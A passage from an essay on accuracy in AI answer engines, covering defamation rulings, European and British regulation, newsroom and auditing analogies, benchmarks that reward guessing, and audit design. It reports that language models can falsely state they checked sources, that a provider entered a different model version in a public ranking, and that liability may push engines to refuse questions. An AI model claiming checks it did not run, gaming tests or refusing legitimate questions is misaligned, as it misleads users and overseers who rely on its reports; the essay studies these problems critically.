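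Volokh and Bambauer, in *Can AI Libel You?*, go further and say that section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. None of the rulings described here decides this question. In its motion to dismiss Starbuck's case, Google made three arguments, about damages, publication and actual malice, and accepted for the purposes of the motion that AI output can be defamatory.

Providers have the weakest case for immunity when an engine makes a claim that none of its sources contains, as Keene alleges, and a stronger one when it accurately repeats a source's mistake. If courts grant immunity only in the second case, providers will have a good reason to compare each draft with its sources, which is one of the least demanding checks. They will have much less reason to check whether the sources are right, although most of the errors in the Stanford audit began with retrieval.

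A German court has gone further than the American courts. The Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), held on 28 May that AI Overviews are Google's own content, so Google cannot rely on EU legal protections for hosts and search engines. The overviews had accused a publishing business of fraud and "subscription traps". According to Security Management's *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers*, Google had not fixed them after a formal warning letter, and the court found that a disclaimer telling users to verify the answer wasn't enough. The court issued an interim injunction against specific claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, and rejected the rest of the application.

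The law firm SKW Schwarz compares the judgment with another German decision on AI output. It finds that the courts took different approaches but agreed that a provider loses most of its protection once readers would take the output as the provider's own statement.

### Regulators' powers in Italy, the EU and Britain

Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened a case in June 2025 against DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. It suspected that DeepSeek had not warned users clearly enough about hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce. In January 2026, the authority announced that it had closed the case without finding a breach, after DeepSeek made binding commitments to give clearer and more immediate warnings. Breaking them can lead to a fine of up to €10 million. The commitments do not set a standard for checking answers.

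Several EU laws impose duties related to accuracy, but none covers ordinary factual errors in general. The General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to keep personal data accurate, which could help someone in Keene's position but not a user who gets a wrong death toll. The AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy from systems it classes as high-risk, which don't normally include general answer engines. The Digital Services Act requires the largest search engines, including Google's, to assess and reduce risks to public debate and health, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. This duty could cover a pattern of bad answers, but not an isolated one.

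From 9 December 2026, new rules under an EU product liability directive apply to software, including AI, and claimants will not need to prove fault. The rules cover injury and property damage but not harm to reputation. It is unclear whether they cover a wrong answer, because the directive says that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim against an Austrian newspaper whose health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic reaction, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. If a chatbot gave the same advice, a court would have to decide whether the answer was information, which the directive excludes, or a defect in the software, which it covers.

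Britain has no general duty of accuracy for answer engines either. The Online Safety Act covers AI search but deals with illegal material and content harmful to children. The Competition and Markets Authority has more useful powers. It can fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover for misleading consumers, which would include false claims about how carefully an engine checks its answers. In October 2025 it designated Google's search business, including AI Overviews and AI Mode, for special conduct rules.

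### Small harms, warnings and refusals

People sue when an error does them serious and provable damage. In England a defamation claimant must show serious harm to reputation, and a business must show serious financial loss. Nobody would sue over being told that Indians make up 10% of merchant sailors instead of 7%, even if a million people read it. Someone defamed in an engine's private answer may never find out.

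A regulator could deal with small errors by sampling answers. If it checked 10,000 and found 8% wrong, the true rate would be within about half a percentage point of that. A charge of 14 cents or more for each estimated error would then make the check in the first example worthwhile. None of the European or British rules described above includes such a charge. An American version would probably fail under the First Amendment, and any government that set the charge would also have to decide which disputed answers were false.

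Warnings let providers reduce their liability at almost no cost. A warning that appears under every answer doesn't show the user which ones are wrong. At an error rate of 8%, someone who took it seriously would have to check 25 answers to find two errors, which cancels most of the benefit of using the engine. The court in *Walters* counted OpenAI's warnings in its favor, the Munich court gave Google no credit for its warnings, and the Illinois and Delaware judges have deferred the question. A court could reasonably accept a specific warning, such as "only one source reports this", because an engine has to do some checking to produce it.

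Heavy penalties, however, may lead providers to stop answering. *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says* (Manic, 2026) predicts that answer engines will become cautious and stop naming businesses they can't clearly identify. The Munich injunction makes this plausible. Suppose people search for the publisher 100 times a day, and a repaired engine still repeats a banned claim once in 1,000 answers. Google would breach the order about every ten days and risk a penalty of up to €250,000 each time. If each refusal costs Google 4 cents, showing no overview for that name would cost it $4 a day.

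Refusals would do the most damage in chatbots, which have no page of links for users to turn to instead, especially if the subjects most likely to sue were also the ones people most needed to ask about. An engine that refused questions about a politician's criminal record would protect its provider from a lawsuit by the politician, whether or not the record was real.

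## Committing to a checking standard that outsiders can test

A provider that checks its answers carefully would like users to know it, since a publisher in Shahanaghi's model earns more once readers are sure that it waits for confirmation. Saying so doesn't help much, because a careless provider can say the same. Suppose half of all providers check properly and all of them claim to. A user who hears the claim should still put the chance that a provider checks properly at 50%. Suppose an outsider then runs a test that careful providers pass 95% of the time and careless ones 30%. A pass raises the estimate to 76%, and a failure lowers it to about 7%.

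An outside test of a provider's checking standard needs a published rule specific enough that a violation would be clear, and a tester the provider doesn't control. The penalty for failing must also outweigh what the provider gains by skipping checks. News organisations, credit rating agencies and pollution auditors have all worked under rules that lacked at least one of these conditions.

### Newsroom rules that put accuracy above speed

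The BBC's editorial guidelines rank due accuracy above speed. *New BBC Editorial Guidelines*, a note by the law firm CMS, dates the statement to July 2005, when the BBC revised its rules after the Hutton inquiry. Lord Hutton had criticised BBC editors for not seeing a script before they let a reporter accuse the government, live on air, of exaggerating the case for war in Iraq.

The rule is almost untestable by itself, because an editor who publishes too soon can say the story seemed accurate enough. Ofcom provides the outside test. On 26 February 2021, a reporter on the BBC's evening news misstated whether Alex Salmond thought Nicola Sturgeon should resign as Scotland's First Minister. Ofcom's *BBC News at Six* (2022), published just over a year later, found that the BBC had broken the rules on accuracy and on-air correction. The finding could embarrass the BBC, but it came far too late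 for people who had watched the programme.

Reuters has rules that are easier to test. Its *Standards & Values* tells journalists that "it's better to be late than wrong", and requires special authorisation for a story that rests on one anonymous source. An editor can check afterwards whether that authorisation was given. But when a rumour is moving a market violently enough, Reuters may publish before confirming or disproving it. This exception applies just when many clients most want speed. Reuters put its full handbook online partly so that readers could see its rules, according to CJR, but they still can't see whether its journalists follow them.

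AFP's *How we work* sets a stricter standard for the French agency's fact checks, which need at least two independent sources for the central claim. Independence matters because sources that share an origin also share its mistakes. The same applies when a user compares two engines.

The Associated Press accepts anonymous sources only for vital information, not opinion or speculation, and normally seeks more than one source (AP, 2024). In November 2022 it nevertheless relied on a single unnamed American intelligence official to report that Russian missiles had killed two people in Poland. The missile was probably a stray from Ukraine's air defences. AP withdrew the story the next day and fired a reporter. The rule didn't prevent the error, but it gave everyone a standard to judge AP by.

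### Why news agencies sell reliability as well as speed

News agencies compete on speed more openly than almost any other news business. Yet the Reuters handbook, in a passage quoted in The Baron's *Handbook of journalism*, describes "a real-time, competitive news service whose reputation rests on reliability". Reliability probably matters so much to agencies because they have unusual customers.

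A newsroom that subscribes to both Reuters and AP can see which reported an event first and which had to correct its report. It also republishes agency copy under its own name, so it suffers when the copy is wrong. Sean Maguire, a senior Reuters editor, pointed out in 2009 that anyone who republishes a libel is as liable as the originator. Because clients pay by subscription, an agency that loses a client loses years of income. AFP's news director told iMediaEthics that the agency began writing editorial standards after a false story hurt its clients.

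Reuters sells checks on videos and posts to broadcasters, governments and social networks as a separate service, *News Verification Services*. These customers can feed the checks directly into their own software. An answer engine's provider could presumably buy something similar.

Serving professional customers doesn't remove the pressure to trade checking for speed, though. The Baron's *Top editor denies Reuters has abandoned accuracy for speed* (2009) describes a dispute over two false reports that Reuters picked up from CNN and Sky News. Maguire defended the policy of repeating important stories from normally reliable outlets, crediting them, and checking quickly afterwards. He said the number of repeated mistakes had not grown, but gave no figures. Pinder, a former Reuters editor, replied in *Accuracy and speed* that Reuters had loosened its rules and now published first. The two men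 disagreed about whether an attributed but unconfirmed report counts as accurate, so both could claim to put accuracy first. An answer engine's checking standard would have to define whether such a report counts.

### When credit rating agencies gained a rival

Rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The company that issues a bond usually pays for the rating, while investors use it for free. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business until Fitch expanded. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007.

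Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, compared industries in which Fitch grew at different rates. Where Fitch grew more, the two older agencies' ratings rose and became less closely related to bond yields, which reflect investors' own view of the risk. The ratings also predicted default less well. In one comparison, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment-grade. When Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

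Default was no harder to predict from company accounts in the industries where Fitch did well, so the problem seems to have been with the ratings. Bond issuers were not dropping the stricter agencies either, since Moody's and S&P rated practically every corporate bond whether or not the issuer paid. Becker and Milbourn conclude that competition reduced the future profits that a good reputation protects. Investors were also slow to discover a bad rating, because a bond may not mature for 10 or 20 years.

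Other researchers have disputed the result. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) found no relation between Fitch's share and rating levels after allowing for unobserved differences between industries. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that the older agencies' ratings of government debt rose after Fitch gained ground but fell after DBRS, a smaller rival, gained ground. Becker and Milbourn themselves cite research in which competition improved the ratings of insurance companies and the work of stock analysts. Investors pay stock analysts indirectly, and the analysts' short-term forecasts soon prove right or wrong.

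These agencies competed for clients rather than to publish first, so the evidence applies best to whoever tests the answer engines. If each provider could hire its own tester, more testers might only make it easier to find a lenient one.

### Changing who pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must submit a yearly audit by a private firm that the factory chooses and pays. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification, and none could serve the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, usually less than it cost to take the readings properly.

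In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement for two years in a randomly chosen half of 473 factories. Auditors were assigned to these factories at random and received a fixed fee from a central fund. Technical agencies made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats.

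Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. The new system cut that share by 80%, to about 6%. The result held when Duflo and colleagues compared the same audit firm's work under both systems, so the improvement came from firms reporting more truthfully once they no longer gained from lying, rather than from finding more honest auditors.

The factories' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly at the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished most severely. Accurate audits seem to have helped because the regulator was prepared to act on them.

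Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as one package, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered most. A less direct comparison suggests that paying for accuracy had its own effect. The auditors were competing for clients, as the rating agencies were, but they weren't hurrying to publish. The experiment is still the best evidence on this subject that changing who hires and pays the checker can change what the checker reports.

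### What AI companies disclose about accuracy

When OpenAI announced new models in 2026, most of the accuracy figures it gave were comparisons with older models. The 62% reduction in errors for Luna, for example, could mean a fall in the error rate from 10% to 3.8% or from 1% to 0.38%, and users would experience those very differently. Google responded to criticism from the *Guardian* and Full Fact by defending particular answers, without giving an overall error rate.

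OpenAI came closer to what users need in the system card, a technical document, that it published with GPT-5 in August 2025. On a sample of real ChatGPT questions, with browsing on, 11.6% of the fast model's answers contained at least one major factual error, compared with 4.8% of the reasoning model's. This suggests the slower model was considerably more accurate, though the two differed in more than speed. OpenAI also chose the questions and ran the grading itself.

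A useful disclosure would give the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions for each mode, along with the response time. A single error rate is easy to misread. Live in the Future, a website, reports that GPT-5.5 scored a record 57% on a knowledge test by the company Artificial Analysis, with a hallucination rate of nearly nine in ten. Artificial Analysis calculates that rate as a share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, not of all questions, so GPT-5.5 gave roughly 38 wrong answers and 5 abstentions for every 100 questions.

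Outside testers have interests too, as the broadcasters in the EBU study did. NewsGuard sells data to AI companies. Full Fact argues that AI companies shouldn't assess their own work, but the charity has taken money from Google and Meta in the past. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems created by Epoch AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed this only after OpenAI had announced a record score. Such interests explain why the Gujarat scheme stopped factories from choosing and paying their own auditors, though they don't show that any result was wrong.

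### Scores that punish a model for checking

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks, the standard tests that companies use to compare models, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess can gain a point and a wrong one scores no worse than "I don't know", so developers who select models by their scores will tend to select models that guess. Search doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing can still raise a model's score whenever the search finds no clear answer.

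A team led by Kalai followed this up with an experiment, published in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They gave four models 4,326 short factual questions, then added a simple check in which each model answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The shares of wrong answers in this table were calculated from the published scores.

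| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude, but it also lowered every model's accuracy score. A provider that ran it would make at least three model calls per question instead of one, and its users would wait longer. The provider would also fall in a ranking by accuracy, so it would face competitive pressure against verification even if response time didn't matter.

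Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers and telling the model how many. If a test should reward an answer only when the model is more than *t* confident, the deduction is *t* ÷ (1 − *t*). At a 75% threshold, the deduction is 3 points. A model with exactly a 75% chance of being right would then gain 0.75 points and lose 0.75 on average, so it would do equally well by abstaining.

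The size of the deduction can decide which mode of an engine looks better. In the earlier example, the fast mode had 910 right answers, 70 wrong ones and 20 abstentions, and the slow mode had 830, 50 and 120.

| Points lost per wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Fast mode's score | Slow mode's score |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | None | 910 | 830 |
| 1 | 50% | 840 | 780 |
| 3 | 75% | 700 | 680 |
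| 9 | 90% | 280 | 380 |

The slow mode scores higher only when the deduction for a wrong answer is more than 4 points. A deduction that large may be right for a question about a drug dose but much too strict for one about a football score, so a public test should report scores at several deductions.

When the questions in the *Nature* experiment included the scoring rule, the check improved all four models' scores at every penalty. With deductions of 3 or 9 points, every model without the check scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. But ordinary users don't attach a scoring rule to their questions, so a provider would have to choose a threshold for them.

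*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), written mostly by OpenAI employees, places much of the responsibility on the people who design leaderboards. Companies can also act on their own. The paper acknowledges that false answers aren't inevitable, because models can abstain. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) found that moderately rewarding models for saying "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

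### Labels and contracts

A label on each answer could show which checks the engine ran. On the morning of the Caracas raid, "No web search" beside ChatGPT's denial would have been a useful warning. A fuller label might read "Searched at 9:02 am; opened 2 of 4 cited pages; found one original report". The label should show how much the engine checked, because a tick alone would look the same whether the engine had compared every sentence with its source or only the first.

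Ordinary software should generate the label from the engine's logs, because a language model can write that it has checked something when it hasn't. *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion to the EBU study, includes false statements about sourcing among its 38 types of failure. An auditor would then need access to a sample of logs to confirm the labels, which would otherwise be unverified claims by the company.

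Most people will ignore a label, so the first customers to act on one will probably be organisations that buy an engine for their staff. Like a news agency's clients, they can compare products before buying and take a large contract elsewhere. Their contracts could set a maximum error rate, require notice before the provider shortens a mode's thinking time, and let the buyer inspect logs.

Suppose the contract allows errors in 5% of answers, and the buyer grades 400 randomly chosen answers each quarter. If the provider pays a penalty for 29 or more errors, a provider with an error rate of exactly 5% will pay by chance about 3% of the time, while one with a 9% error rate will pay about 90% of the time. The buyer should also limit how often the provider can abstain, or the provider could pass by refusing difficult questions. But consumers may gain nothing from these contracts if the provider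 runs the extra checks only for business accounts.

### An audit built on the Gujarat scheme

For consumer products, a regulator or an independent body could collect a fee from every large provider and use it to hire testers. It would assign testers to engines at random and have a second team repeat 20% of the work. A tester who falsified ten results would have an 89% chance of having at least one rechecked.

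The recheck would need to work differently from Gujarat's, because a factory's emissions change fairly slowly, while an engine can give a different answer to the same question a minute later. The second team should regrade the saved answers and also ask some of the questions again to see whether the overall error rate is similar.

Such an audit needn't be expensive. Testing six engines in two modes, with 2,200 questions per mode, produces 26,400 answers. If AI judges grade most of them and people grade a random tenth, spending half an hour on each answer at $50 an hour, the human grading costs $66,000.

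Finding a large enough consequence is harder. In the earlier break-even example, skipping a check saved the provider about $5,450 a day on a million questions, or $490,500 over 90 days. If a quarterly audit has a 90% chance of exposing the omission, the provider must expect a failed audit to cost it at least $545,000 to offset that saving. Bad publicity might cost that much for a company selling to hospitals or law firms. The provider of a free chatbot with few dissatisfied users probably wouldn't lose that much without a fine or the loss of a contract.

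### How a provider can pass without checking more

Full Fact publishes its questions with its model answers, which lets anyone challenge the grading. It also lets a provider fix those 22 answers and change nothing else. This problem is easier to avoid in news than in most subjects, because testers can write new questions about events that happened after the provider trained its model, then publish each set after using it.

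A provider could still give testers a better product than the public gets. In April 2025 Meta entered a public ranking with a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that differed from the one it released. Volkswagen's diesel cars used their full pollution controls only when they detected an official emissions test, and researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. Testers of answer engines can similarly check what the public gets by using consumer accounts and phrasing questions as ordinary users do.

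A standard that required only a link beside every claim would be even easier to pass, because a citation would count as proof of checking. In one example from the EBU toolkit, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope although the page it cited reported his death. In another, Copilot said NATO had 30 members and correctly cited a 2023 news article, but Sweden's entry had since brought the number to 32.

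Comparing the answer with the cited page would have caught the error about the pope but not the one about NATO, which required checking the article's date. A standard should therefore measure how many sampled claims the linked pages support and how many were still true when the user asked. It should give no credit for merely including links.
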